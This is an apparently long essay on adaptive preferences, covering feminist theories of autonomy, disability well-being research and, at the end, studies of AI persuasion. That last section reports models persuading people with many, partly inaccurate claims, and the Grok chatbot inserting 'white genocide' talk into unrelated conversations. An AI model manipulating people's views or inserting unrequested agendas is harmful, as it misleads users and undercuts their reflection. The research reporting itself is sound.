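This is also how Khader answers the charge of cultural imperialism. She denies that her minimal idea of flourishing belongs to any one culture, and expects people who discuss it respectfully to find common ground. They probably will about clean water. Seclusion is harder, because everyone could agree that women need some freedom of movement but disagree about how much. The discussion may also be less equal than it looks, because if a visitor can pay for a well, villagers have a reason to agree with her about other things.

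### Suspect, inquire, deliberate, intervene

Suppose a nurse from an aid agency comes to the hungry woman's village. She could follow Khader's approach in four steps.

1. *Suspect.* The nurse weighs the women and finds that many are underweight. They tell her that they like to eat last. She now has a reason to find out more, but not yet a reason to interfere.
2. *Inquire.* She asks what would happen if they ate earlier, what they gain by waiting, and what they would do if there were plenty of food.
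3. *Deliberate.* She and the women discuss what it means to be well fed and whether their present habits allow it. The nurse says what she thinks, and may change her mind.
4. *Intervene with them.* The women help to choose both the aim and the means. They might want families to eat together, or they might prefer a daily meal at the clinic that nobody expects them to share.

Khader warns of three mistakes, and the nurse could make any of them in her inquiry. One is to attribute a woman's preference to her psychology when it is due to her circumstances. If a woman's husband hits her when she eats before him, her saying "I prefer to eat last" shows how she ranks two bad options, not that she would still eat last in a safe home. Baber accuses Nussbaum of this mistake.

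Another mistake is to treat flourishing as a single quantity and overlook the trade-offs people face between different parts of it. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband because she might lose his income and her physical safety if she refused. A health worker who concluded that she didn't care about her health, or couldn't stand up for herself, would misunderstand her. The reviewer finds the example odd, since the woman may be choosing to die later of HIV rather than sooner from hunger or assault. Either way, she needs money and safety more than advice about condoms.

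Philosophers disagree about whether to count choices made under bad conditions as adaptive preferences. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a mother who can't feed her daughter and realises that the daughter's survival depends on marrying a man with money. According to the paper, the prevailing view, especially among those who follow Khader's classification, counts this as a kind of adaptive preference. The paper argues against that view and proposes to keep the term for certain psychological traits. A reviewer wonders why Khader doesn't just describe such cases as choices made under bad conditions. Khader replies, in effect, that a choice can be rational and still come from an adapted preference, and that an agency should then change the conditions and leave the preference alone.

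The narrower use of the term seems better for an assessor. The mother would rather her daughter marry than starve, and the assessor has no reason to discount that preference. The assessor would be wrong only to take it as support for marrying off daughters who have enough to eat.

The last mistake is to confuse difference with deprivation. A visitor to the Sufi Pirzadi women might see their veils and seclusion and assume they are missing out on a good life. The women themselves see both benefits and drawbacks in these practices. A careful visitor would find out, for example, whether a woman in seclusion has friends, can see a doctor, and has learned to read.

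People can also excuse real deprivation as mere difference. Some Western feminists thought recognising the agency of women in other cultures meant keeping quiet about their oppression. Khader's *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and "Other" Women's Power* (2017) rejects this conclusion and suggests asking which forms of power make relations between men and women more just. The higher standing the Pirzadi women see in seclusion may be a real form of power, but it doesn't obviously make them more equal to men.

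Doctors can inquire in much the same way. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* (2026) argues that they shouldn't evaluate a patient's preference in isolation, because the patient and their world have shaped each other since long before the appointment. The doctor first has to understand how the preference came to make sense to the patient. A man who refuses a wheelchair, for instance, may live in a town where people in wheelchairs can't get into the shops.

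The deliberation can be informal. The philosopher Diana Meyers, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, describes education programmes for women in communities that practise female genital cutting. One invited them to explore their feelings about their sexuality. Another asked them to empathise with women who had become infected and the families of those who had died. A third had them imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but came from different cultures. A woman who learns that others of her faith live without the practice can take that into account without giving up any of her religious beliefs.

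Khader thinks such conversations usually have something to build on, because people with adapted preferences still want what is good for them in some parts of their lives. The hungry woman may eat last but insist on seeing a doctor when she is ill, or hide some money from her husband. Khader accuses Nussbaum and Sen, among others, of missing this. The reviewer agrees with the point but doubts that they missed it.

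If the women choose the aims and the methods, it is hard to accuse the nurse of coercing them. Khader admits that her theory is harder to apply to someone who still doesn't want to flourish after discussing it. The reviewer suggests asking whether this preference harms others by reinforcing oppression. A mother who always eats last may teach her daughters to do the same. This is a good reason to serve meals at the girls' school, but not to overrule the mother about her own dinner.

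The reviewer also worries that, if autonomy isn't the problem, people with adapted preferences will seem to need outside help. But the person who follows the four steps doesn't have to be an outsider. Vasanti, who now helps other battered women, may be better at following them than most nurses.

### Oshana: power over one's own life

Khader thinks the problem lies in a person's conditions and flourishing, not in a lack of autonomy. Other feminist philosophers think people had misunderstood autonomy. On relational theories, a person's autonomy depends partly on her relationships and social position. On some of these theories, other people affect her autonomy causally, by helping or hindering her ability to reflect. On stronger versions, certain relationships or social conditions are part of what autonomy is.

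The philosopher Marina Oshana takes the second approach. On her account, autonomous people have actual power and authority over the choices that shape their lives. She gives the example of feudal serfs, who lived under a lord's protection. Because the lord controlled the general and routine aspects of a serf's life, the serf lacked autonomy even if he thought clearly about his situation and warmly approved of it. A person who deliberately puts herself in such a position also loses autonomy.

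An assessor applying this test has to find out what happens when a woman says no. The assessor could ask who owns the house, whether the woman can spend money or see a friend without permission, and what happened the last time she disagreed with her husband about something important. These questions are easier to answer than questions about how she formed her desires in childhood. The answers also reveal a danger that an assessor can miss when the woman is content, since a kind husband may die and leave her dependent on an unkind brother-in-law.

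However, a lack of power doesn't show that someone's approval is unreliable. A monk who has vowed obedience has given his abbot authority over where he lives and what he does all day. If he has been a monk for thirty years and says he loves it, few people would discount his report because he can't choose his own timetable. Oshana's test gives an assessor a reason to check that he could leave, and perhaps to worry if he couldn't, but she can learn much less from it about whether he is happy.

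### Westlund: readiness to answer for a commitment

Andrea Westlund, another relational theorist, denies that subordination alone makes a woman less autonomous. She imagines two fundamentalist women who accept subordination. One is prepared to respond to criticism of her way of life, even if the arguments don't convince her, and the other is not. Westlund considers only the first woman autonomous.

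Her test is whether a person is disposed to hold herself answerable to outside criticism, so it doesn't matter whether the woman's desires harmonize or how she was brought up. The Deferential Wife would almost certainly fail, because if someone asked why her own friendships counted for so little, she would either have no answer or repeat her husband's.

Answerability also matters for Khader's third step, because the nurse can't deliberate with someone who won't consider reasons. But an assessor has to interpret silence carefully. A woman who refuses to discuss her marriage with a stranger may be afraid of her husband or think it is none of the stranger's business. She might answer the same questions from her sister.

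Critics say the answerability test is too easy to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an eighteen-year-old student who has friends and does well at college, but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. She may be able to explain and defend the standards of beauty she is trying to meet precisely because she has absorbed them so well. People who fully accept oppressive rules often have the confidence to argue for them. Answerability is therefore better evidence that someone can take part in a discussion about her life than that her approval of it is well founded.

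### Terlazzo: good options, any choice

Terlazzo thinks her objection to Nussbaum also applies to Khader. She argues that a government with a perfectionist standard can leave people free to act on their convictions and still fail to treat them as authorities on their own good. She imagines a woman who finds uncut female genitals ugly and, after careful thought, wants to have hers cut. Even if the government let her, it would be telling her that her considered conviction could never be compatible with her flourishing.

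In *Adaptive preferences and children's options*, Terlazzo proposes to test whether a preference is adapted by judging the alternatives the person had. A preference is autonomous, and therefore not adapted, only if the person was exposed to alternatives that were both live and valuable while developing it. A live option is roughly one that she could realistically imagine taking. Becoming an astronaut isn't a live option for a village girl who has only read about it in a comic, though the career may be valuable. Someone choosing between two violent husbands may have live options, but neither is valuable. Someone who has had good enough alternatives can choose anything, including a life that outsiders find unattractive or demeaning.

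The test still depends on a standard of what is good, because somebody has to judge whether the alternatives were valuable. But the government only has to tell a woman that she deserved better options, not that what she wants is worthless.

Terlazzo's test also flags preferences that harm nobody. A fisherman on a remote island might enjoy good health, close friends and his work, but never have had a realistic alternative. The test counts his liking for fishing as adapted, although a development agency has no reason to spend time on it.

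Terlazzo also treats adults differently from children. She wants institutions to respect that adults have already built their lives around their preferences, including adapted ones, but to try to prevent adaptation in children, who are still forming theirs. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) later gave a further reason for caution with adults. She argues that because some experiences transform people, the same adapted preference can be bad for a person from the perspective of one time in her life and good for her from another. A girl who wanted to be a doctor may have had good reason to dread becoming a housewife, but thirty years later she may be a different sort of person, for whom running a home is a large part of a good life.

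### A proposal to combine them

Khader and Terlazzo agree that a preference is not adapted if the person has good alternatives, reflects on them, and still keeps it. Terlazzo requires that she actually have the alternatives and reflect on them. For Khader, it is enough that she would keep the preference if she had good alternatives, whether or not she would reflect on them.

Weimer argues that Khader can't justify this exception by appealing to flourishing. A woman who goes on starving herself when there is plenty to eat is just as hungry as one who never had the choice. The best reason to leave her alone is that the decision is really hers, and that reason appeals to her autonomy. Terlazzo has the opposite problem. The contented fisherman shows that a politically useful test must also consider whether a preference is bad for the person. Weimer therefore recommends a test that considers both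 autonomy and flourishing, and sketches two versions.

On one version, a preference is adapted if it is incompatible with basic flourishing and the person had no *valuable* alternatives that she could recognise and seriously consider. The other version drops the word "valuable", so a preference is not adapted if she had alternatives she herself thought worth considering. Weimer uses the example of a clinically depressed man who prefers not to seek help. Suppose he has seriously considered two other plans, seeing a crystal healer and spending a month alone in a dark room, which outsiders think are useless. His preference is adapted on the first version but not on the second.

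Weimer thinks the first version is politically more useful and the second more respectful, and chooses the second because respect should come first. That is a reasonable basis for deciding whether officials may question the man's decision, but a less convincing one for judging how he would fare with treatment. He has learned nothing about antidepressants from comparing crystals with a dark room, so his rejection of treatment is poor evidence that it wouldn't help.

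### Marta again

The case of Marta, whose parents took her out of school at twelve, shows where these accounts disagree. Suppose she is in good health, but her brothers own the house, control all the money and decide when she may travel. She says she wants to keep looking after them. Each row of the table adds a different fact about her.

| What the assessor learns | Khader | Oshana | Terlazzo |
|---|---|---|---|
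| Marta has never had a real chance to live differently | Adapted if her dependence puts her below basic flourishing and better conditions might change her mind | Marta lacks autonomy | Adapted |
| At twenty-five she seriously considered a good job in her cousin's shop, and turned it down | Probably not adapted | Marta still lacks autonomy | Not adapted |
| She never had another option, but her brothers now pay her a wage, have given her a share of the house and let her decide where she goes | Not adapted, if she now has a decent life | Marta is probably autonomous | Still adapted |

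The job offer makes no difference to Oshana's verdicts because they are about Marta, not her preference, and Marta was as dependent on her brothers after turning the job down as she was before. For Terlazzo the job offer matters most, and the wage came too late to affect how Marta formed her commitment. Khader's verdict in the third row depends on how Marta's commitment affects her life now. The commitment no longer keeps her poor or dependent, so it does not meet the first condition for being adapted.

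In the first row, Khader's approach also encourages the assessor to split Marta's preference into parts. Marta may be devoted to her brothers and also worry about what will become of her when they die. The assessor could help her get a pension and a legal right to stay in the house without questioning her devotion.

The accounts also differ in how they treat guesses about what a person would have chosen. If everyone who knows Marta is sure that she would have turned down any job, Khader's third condition isn't met, so her preference isn't adapted on Khader's account. Terlazzo would still call it adapted, because nobody ever gave her the chance to take a job. Terlazzo's rule is safer when the guess comes from the brothers, who benefit from her unpaid housework.

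They would probably agree about Marta's niece, if the brothers planned to take her out of school at twelve too. Staying in school would give her a better chance of a decent life, more control over it as an adult, and some real alternatives to keeping house.

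## Guard against wrongful discounts: what disability shows

Many people expect that they would be miserable if they became paralysed or lost their sight. When a paralysed woman says that her life is good, they may suspect that she has got used to a bad condition and no longer notices how bad it is. Her case differs from that of the women of Mahabubnagar, who thought they were well nourished, because a nurse could have checked whether they were. The suspicion about the paralysed woman often rests on the observer's guess about what her life is like, and these guesses are often wrong.

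### The disability paradox

For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was excellent or good. Albrecht and Devlieger call this a paradox because most outside observers would think these people lived undesirable lives.

They explain it by noting that quality of life, in the interviews, depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit and on good relationships with other people. This was true whether people rated their lives as good or poor. A woman who can't walk might therefore rate her life higher than a neighbour who can walk but has quarrelled with everyone she knows.

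The figure counts against the assumption that a serious disability almost always makes a life bad, though nearly half of the group gave a lower rating. It doesn't show that disabled people are as satisfied as everyone else, because it doesn't compare them with similar people who aren't disabled.

A physical measurement can also miss things that a person's own report includes. In *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues (2021) interviewed 28 British stroke survivors four to six months after their strokes. Eight had significant disabilities but rated their health as good or excellent. They tended to set themselves small daily goals, and most had encouraging families and therapists. Seven others had little disability but rated their health as fair or poor, and they often talked about pain, tiredness and worry.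 The researchers measured disability with an index of everyday activities, which doesn't record how tired or frightened someone is, so these seven were probably not misjudging their health.

### How far happiness recovers

Hedonic adaptation is the partial or full return of happiness to its earlier level after a lasting change in circumstances. The best way to measure it is a panel study, which interviews the same people year after year, ideally starting before they become disabled. Suppose a man rates his life at 7.5 out of 10 before an accident, 5 soon afterwards and 6.5 five years later. He has regained 1.5 of the 2.5 points he lost, so his adaptation is 60% complete.

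Panel studies too show that adaptation to disability is often partial. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, cites the psychologist Richard Lucas, who linked long-term disability to lasting changes in well-being in two nationally representative panels. Hashmi, Keating and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, describe two further studies. In a German study, people who became disabled when they were young or old reported steeper falls in life satisfaction than people who became disabled in mid-life. A Dutch study of older people whose physical abilities were declining found evidence of the disability paradox in life satisfaction and depressed mood, but not in positive feelings, so people may stay as satisfied with their lives, and become no more depressed, but enjoy themselves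 less.

In their own study, Hashmi and colleagues followed 3,724 Australians who reported a disability in 2011, some of them until 2021. They sorted people by how their health-related quality of life changed:

| Course of the scores | Share of people |
|---|---|
| High throughout | 33% |
| Moderate, then improving | 18.9% |
| Nearly as good as the high group at first, then deteriorating | 11.6% |
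| Low throughout | 36.5% |

People in the high group tended to have fewer disabilities and higher incomes. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that there is no paradox, because some disabled people fare better than others.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the score combines physical functioning, pain, mental health, energy, social life and limits on daily activities. A cheerful woman who uses a wheelchair loses points because she can't walk, so her score can't show whether she is content. Researchers usually decide how many points to deduct for each problem by asking members of the public to value imaginary conditions, much as the interviewers did with 2,311 adults in India. The score may therefore include the guesses that are in doubt. Some people in the high group may also have recovered, since a quarter of those with one disability in any year reported none the next time they were asked.

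The study is still a useful warning against treating all disabilities alike. Psychosocial disabilities multiplied the relative risk of being in the low group rather than the high group by about six, and physical disabilities by about 3.5.

An, Roh and Kwon (2025), in *Health and Socio-Demographic Factors Affecting Happiness Among Korean Adults*, report less happiness than the word "paradox" might suggest. In a 2023 government survey, 7,581 disabled adults rated their happiness from 0 to 10. Only 35.3% gave 7 or more, 50.6% gave 4 to 6, and 14.1% gave 3 or less. The survey had no comparison group, but An and colleagues cite earlier research in which disabled people were significantly less happy than others. In one British study, disabled women were 14–15% less likely to be happy than people without disabilities, and disabled men were 15–17% less likely.

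The Korean results also suggest that much of the unhappiness comes from how people live and how others treat them. Respondents with paid work had about four times the odds of being happy of those without it. Among people with moderate disabilities, those who always felt discriminated against had an eighth of the odds of those who never did. Needing help with walking made no significant difference to these odds, but being able to go out alone did. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether work made them happy or happy people found it easier to keep a job.

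None of this gives an assessor a reason to discount what a happy disabled person says. The evidence that disabled people are less happy on average comes largely from asking them. An assessor who believes the 14.1% who said they were unhappy needs a further reason to doubt the 35.3% who said they were happy.

### What healthy people expect

Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, reports that patients with conditions including cancer, stroke, arthritis and muscular dystrophy rate their quality of life higher than healthy people imagine it to be. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, gives an especially large gap. Among people paralysed by high spinal cord injuries, 86% rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17% of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians expected such a life to be that good.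 Not Dead Yet, the campaign group that compiled these facts, had a reason to pick dramatic ones. "Average" is also vague, because a paralysed man might be comparing himself with other paralysed people, but it is hard to explain a gap of 69 percentage points by that vagueness alone.

Graham gives two reasons for the pessimism. One is the focusing illusion, in which people who imagine a disability think mostly about what it would change. Someone who imagines going blind thinks about never seeing her children's faces again, and forgets that she would still talk to them, eat with them and laugh at their jokes. The other is that healthy people underestimate how well they would adapt. They don't foresee that they would learn new ways of doing things or come to care about different things.

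Observers can be too pessimistic about life with a disability even when people adapt to it only partially. Suppose an observer had predicted that, five years after his accident, the man in the invented example would rate his life at 4. That prediction would have been 2.5 points too low, even though the man would still be a point less happy than he was before the accident.

Patients can also have trouble knowing in advance what a treatment will mean to them. Pols and Limburg (2015), in *A Matter of Taste?*, studied Dutch patients with ALS, a fatal disease that gradually paralyses people and often makes swallowing hard. Many patients postponed having a feeding tube for as long as they could. Doctors planned a trial to compare letting patients choose the timing with letting doctors choose it, but had to abandon the trial because patients refused to enrol. Early in the illness, a patient may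 see the tube as a symbol of decline. Later, when swallowing takes up much of the day, the tube can be a relief. Some patients continue to dislike how it looks, while others never mind.

Forecasts are hardest to check when patients can't speak. Graham discusses people who seem to be in a vegetative state but are aware, and who can show it by imagining an activity on request while researchers scan their brains. One man, whom doctors had presumed vegetative for 12 years, answered yes-or-no questions this way, indicating that he enjoyed watching hockey on television and was not in pain. Anyone who had assumed he was in constant pain would have been wrong, though his answers don't prove that his life was good. Graham argues that people who think such lives are not worth living should have to provide evidence.

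### What people mean by their answers

If errors in healthy people's forecasts explain the whole gap between those forecasts and patients' ratings, an assessor has no reason to discount what patients say. But patients might also have changed how they use the scale, which is called scale recalibration. Suppose a woman rated her life at 8 before her injury and rates it at 8 now. If 8 used to mean "I can do nearly everything I want" and now means "I am doing well for someone in my position", she gives the same rating even though her life has got worse.

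To test for recalibration, researchers can ask questions whose meaning is less likely to shift, such as how many days in the past week a patient felt low. They can also ask patients at random moments of the day how they feel. If recalibration explained the whole gap, patients' answers to these questions would be about as bad as healthy people expect. Anchoring vignettes can also help if patients judge themselves and the people in the vignettes by the same standard.

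Graham concludes from the research that recalibration can't be the main explanation for the gap, although it affects some answers. For example, people tend to rate their health by comparison with others their age, and they answer differently when they know they are being surveyed as patients. Recalibration could also make adaptation look more complete than it is. If the man in the invented example now uses the scale more generously, he has regained less than 60% of the happiness he lost.

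Graham and Naci (2021), in *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury*, discuss the broader idea of response shift, in which people adopt new standards for judging their health or well-being. This isn't always an error. A former runner who now cares more about her friends than about sport may rate her life highly because her friendships are going well. An assessor who "corrected" her rating to fit her old priorities would be judging her life by standards she no longer holds.

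Ethnographers have reason to worry about a different problem, which is that a person asked about her quality of life may answer by naming the good things she still has. Mavaddat and colleagues interviewed stroke survivors, including a woman in her late eighties who thanked God every morning for a new day and loved chatting with her carers. When a woman like this says that her life is good, she may mean that it has good things in it, without ever having weighed them against what she lost.

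Pols and Limburg complain that researchers often don't know what quality-of-life scores measure. They point out that "quality" can mean how good something is or what it is like. A patient who talks about his morning cup of tea may be describing his life without rating it, but a questionnaire can only record a rating.

This is a good reason not to infer too much from the 54.3% figure, but it gives little support to the view that disabled people are deluded about their lives. The old woman really does have her carers' company. An assessor who also wants to know about her losses should ask about them, for instance what she misses most and what she would change.

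### Barnes: the diagnosis assumes what it should prove

Elizabeth Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects to dismissing disabled people's testimony as adapted preferences. She thinks that being physically disabled, like being gay, is a way of being different from most people. In her view, disability can make life harder, but it doesn't in itself make a person worse off. In another paper, Barnes (2009) denies that this view would make it permissible to cause disabilities or to withhold treatment for them.

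Marsh quotes her main argument from a later book. On Nussbaum's account, a preference is adapted only if it is for something the person shouldn't prefer. To apply the label to people who like their disabled lives, an assessor would "need to assume that being disabled is somehow bad or suboptimal". But the assessor and the disabled person disagree about exactly that, so applying the label can't settle their disagreement.

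The odds formula shows how this mistake works. Suppose an assessor thinks that only one in five people with a certain disability has a good life, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. If people with good lives are three times as likely to approve of their lives as people with bad ones, a person's approval should raise the odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. But suppose the assessor reasons that because such lives are usually bad, the approval must be adaptation. She then cuts the ratio to 1, treating approval as equally likely whether the life is good or bad, and the probability stays at 20%. She has counted her low opinion of disabled lives twice, once in the prior odds and again in dismissing the testimony, so no amount of such testimony could change her mind.

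Barnes also argues that the diagnosis would dismiss too much. Anyone could tell a gay man that he only thinks he is happy because he has adapted to being gay. Many people in the 1950s would have found that plausible, because they thought it was common sense that being gay was worse than being straight. Barnes concludes that common sense has often been wrong about the well-being of minorities. If people believe what others say about their own lives but regularly doubt disabled people, they may be committing what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, which means giving someone's word less credit because of prejudice.

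### How much a person can know about her own case

Marsh sympathises with Barnes but thinks that her arguments support some kinds of testimony better than others. He imagines a deaf woman called Anita, who might make any of these claims:

1. She is happy, and she values being deaf.
2. Being deaf doesn't make her worse off, or wouldn't in a just society.
3. Physically disabled people in general are no worse off than others, or wouldn't be in a just society.

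Anita's experience is excellent evidence for the first claim. It is weaker evidence for the second if she has never been able to hear, because she is comparing her life with one she hasn't lived. Marsh says the same about himself. He feels sure he is happier as a philosopher in Minnesota than he would have been as a lawyer in Australia, but admits he probably doesn't know this. A hearing man who says he would have been less happy if he had been born deaf is no better placed than Anita to make the comparison.

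The third claim is the weakest because disabled people disagree about it. Marsh quotes the philosopher Eric Steinhart, who says his disabilities, including osteoarthritis, would not be good in any sense even if all stigma disappeared. Ellen Painter Dollar, who writes about living with a bone disorder, says bones shouldn't crack under the weight of a laptop. In a study of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, 58% didn't want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Marsh notes that even if only 5% or 10% of disabled people strongly disliked their disabilities for physical reasons, this could lower the average.

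This seems the best reply to Barnes, because it lets an assessor believe what Anita says about her happiness without accepting a general theory of disability. Marsh's answer to the argument about gay people is less convincing. He says a sceptic can apply the diagnosis only to conditions she thinks are bad, so she needn't dismiss gay people's testimony. That makes her consistent, but it gives nobody else a reason to trust her choice of conditions.

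Marsh also uses Barnes's argument about past mistakes against her. Marsh imagines a hermit who neither wants nor can enjoy other people's company, and who says that this is just a way of being different. Many people, perhaps including Barnes, would doubt him. But he too could point out that people have been wrong about minorities before.

Marsh still wants people to trust disabled people more. If ordinary psychological processes can leave millions of disabled people mistaken about their lives, they can do the same to everyone else. He suggests that people are not clearly much happier than they were a century ago, despite being richer, freer and longer-lived, and that most people have an optimism bias. A healthy man who puts a blind woman's contentment down to adaptation should therefore ask how much of his own contentment has the same cause. Marsh also argues from moral risk. Wrongly doubting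 disabled people hurts and disrespects them, so people who are unsure should at least listen harder.

### Begon: keep the concept, but use it for less

Begon agrees with much of Barnes's criticism of Nussbaum, but disputes the claim that any capability list must treat disabled lives as deficient. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, she argues that whether a list does so depends on what it requires. Nussbaum's list includes being able to use the senses, but this needn't mean all five. Begon borrows from Barnes the testimony of Keller, a deaf and blind writer who describes a world full of beauty that she knows by touch.

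Begon divides impairments by whether they would still take away a central capability if society treated people well. Deafness and dwarfism would not. A deaf child may get a poor education because her teachers insist on lip-reading, but teaching her in sign language would help. Chronic pain and severe paralysis take away central capabilities whatever society does. The division can shift as technology improves. A person who can't walk may lack mobility until she gets a wheelchair, and then the main obstacles are stairs and narrow doors.

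On this view, Anita's liking for deafness is not adapted in any way that matters to justice. But suppose no employer in her town would hire deaf people, and she came to think that nobody needs the chance to do meaningful work. Begon would exclude that opinion from debates about entitlements, even if Anita is sensible not to long for a job she can't get.

Begon is less persuasive about people whose impairments unavoidably take away a capability. If a severely paralysed man said that mobility was not essential to a good life, she would not let his view decide what other people are owed. But she also says that people's rejection of an opportunity counts if they have experienced that opportunity. A man who became paralysed at forty has experienced mobility, so by that rule his view should count. Begon thinks few people hold such views in any case, because people who accept their paralysis rarely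 deny that being able to move is valuable.

In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, Begon also separates what people choose from what they would prefer if they had better options. A disabled student may rationally decide against university because the universities she could attend treat disabled people badly. Her choice doesn't show that they are treating her fairly, since she might enrol if an accessible one opened. An official who heard only that she "didn't want to go" would miss this. Begon's approach avoids silencing people as long as the official also asks what would change her mind.

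### Which tests would dismiss Anita

Suppose Anita, who has been deaf from birth, has a good education, a job and close friends, and says she is happy and likes being deaf. The tests give very different results in her case.

| Test | Probable result for Anita |
|---|---|
| Present endorsement (Frankfurt) | Passes, since she approves of liking her life |
| Hidden explanations (Colburn) | Passes if she would still like being deaf after learning why she does |
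| Comparison with physical condition (Sen) | No mismatch, since she already says that she is deaf |
| Live and valuable alternatives (Terlazzo) | Adapted if hearing has to be one of the alternatives; otherwise not |
| A list that requires all five senses | Adapted |
| A list that requires some rich use of the senses (Begon) | Not adapted |

The list that requires all five senses is the clearest source of wrongful discounts, because it judges Anita's life by her hearing. Graham and Naci explain why bodily function is a poor guide to well-being. Blindness restricts people less in an accessible city than in the countryside, but more in a society where everyone reads than in one where nobody does. People also care about different things, so a man may score lower on a questionnaire for having few friends even though he has never wanted many.

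The present-endorsement test doesn't discount Anita's preferences, but it would also accept those of Khader's hungry woman, so this result alone is not a reason to rely on the test. Begon notes that procedural tests for hidden reasons or inconsistency don't discount disabled people's preferences either, because these preferences often fit well with their other beliefs.

Barnes later proposed looking for discord instead, so that a preference is unreliable if it clashes with the rest of a person's life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. A battered wife who says she wants to stay but dreads her husband coming home would fail this test, while Anita would pass. Begon objects that the test would miss women who have calmly accepted milder kinds of sexism. It might also catch too many people, since a job or marriage that someone is glad to have can still cause stress and fear. Discord is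 therefore better as a reason to ask more questions than as a decisive test.

### A check before discounting

An assessor can avoid many of these errors by asking two questions before she discounts someone's approval.

1. *Would the same rule dismiss testimony that I accept?* She should write the rule down without mentioning the group she has in mind, and then apply it to other people, including herself.
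2. *Does my doubt depend on a forecast, and is the forecast reliable?* If she is imagining how she would feel in the other person's place, she should find out how well such predictions have matched the reports of people who have lived that way.

An assessor might want to discount Anita's liking for deafness because Anita has never been able to hear. The same rule would discount a hearing man's liking for hearing, so the assessor should either drop it or apply it to both. The assessor could still say that neither of them knows which life is better. If her real reason is that she would hate to be deaf, her doubt fails the second question, because healthy people are often too pessimistic about disability.

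She has much better grounds for doubting what the women of Mahabubnagar used to believe. The rule would discount people's belief that they are well nourished if they are severely underweight and have had no chance to learn about nutrition. Most people would accept having that rule applied to them. It doesn't depend on a forecast either, since a nurse can weigh the women.

The hermit is a harder case. An assessor who doubts that he is content may be unable to state any rule except that people need company. If she has no evidence that people like him are secretly lonely or come to regret their solitude, she should believe him, however strange she finds his contentment.

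The second question applies to gloomy reports as well as happy ones. The man who would rather die than lose his leg is also making a forecast. If there is time, the surgeon can ask whether he would like to talk to a few people who have had the operation, including one who regrets it.

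## Establish what persuasive AI can do to people's approval

Engineered approval is approval that exists because some agent set out to produce it. An assessor who suspects that AI talked a population into contentment is relying on a forecast of how far AI can change people's minds, and she should check it just as she would check a healthy person's guess about life in a wheelchair. There is now good evidence about how much AI can change someone's political opinions in 15 minutes, but much less about how much it can change their opinion of their own life.

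### What one conversation can do

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments that paired 76,977 British adults with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. On average, the models moved people 9.4 points further than a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

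The AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models moved people by 10.6 points when told to use facts and evidence, but by only 8.3 when told to be as persuasive as possible. Extra training in choosing persuasive replies also helped, raising one small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point.

The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to persuade people, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

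In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested AI against people, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The 6,923 people whom the AI and humans tried to persuade did not know which they were talking to.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
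| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI also persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

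Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to match the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This makes Dworkin's condition of procedural independence hard to apply. Giving people facts normally helps them reflect, but the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, too many for anyone to check in fourteen minutes. People were also bad at spotting false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

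### How much of it lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In the 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

Some smaller experiments found that the effects of persuasion did not fade, but they stopped after two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements and that the shift was still there two weeks later. The experiment had only about fifty participants, and the two-week result only just reached statistical significance after the researchers removed two outliers.

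*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) is more relevant to an assessor. It had 400 participants and found that conversations with an AI made people more intellectually humble, which roughly means readier to accept that they might be wrong. The effect had not faded after 14 days. Most people would call this an improvement, but it suggests that AI can change how people reflect as well as what they think, and the tests of Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman all rely on people's reflection.

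Many conversations with a chatbot might have a lasting effect even if the effect of one fades. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a subtler version of this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

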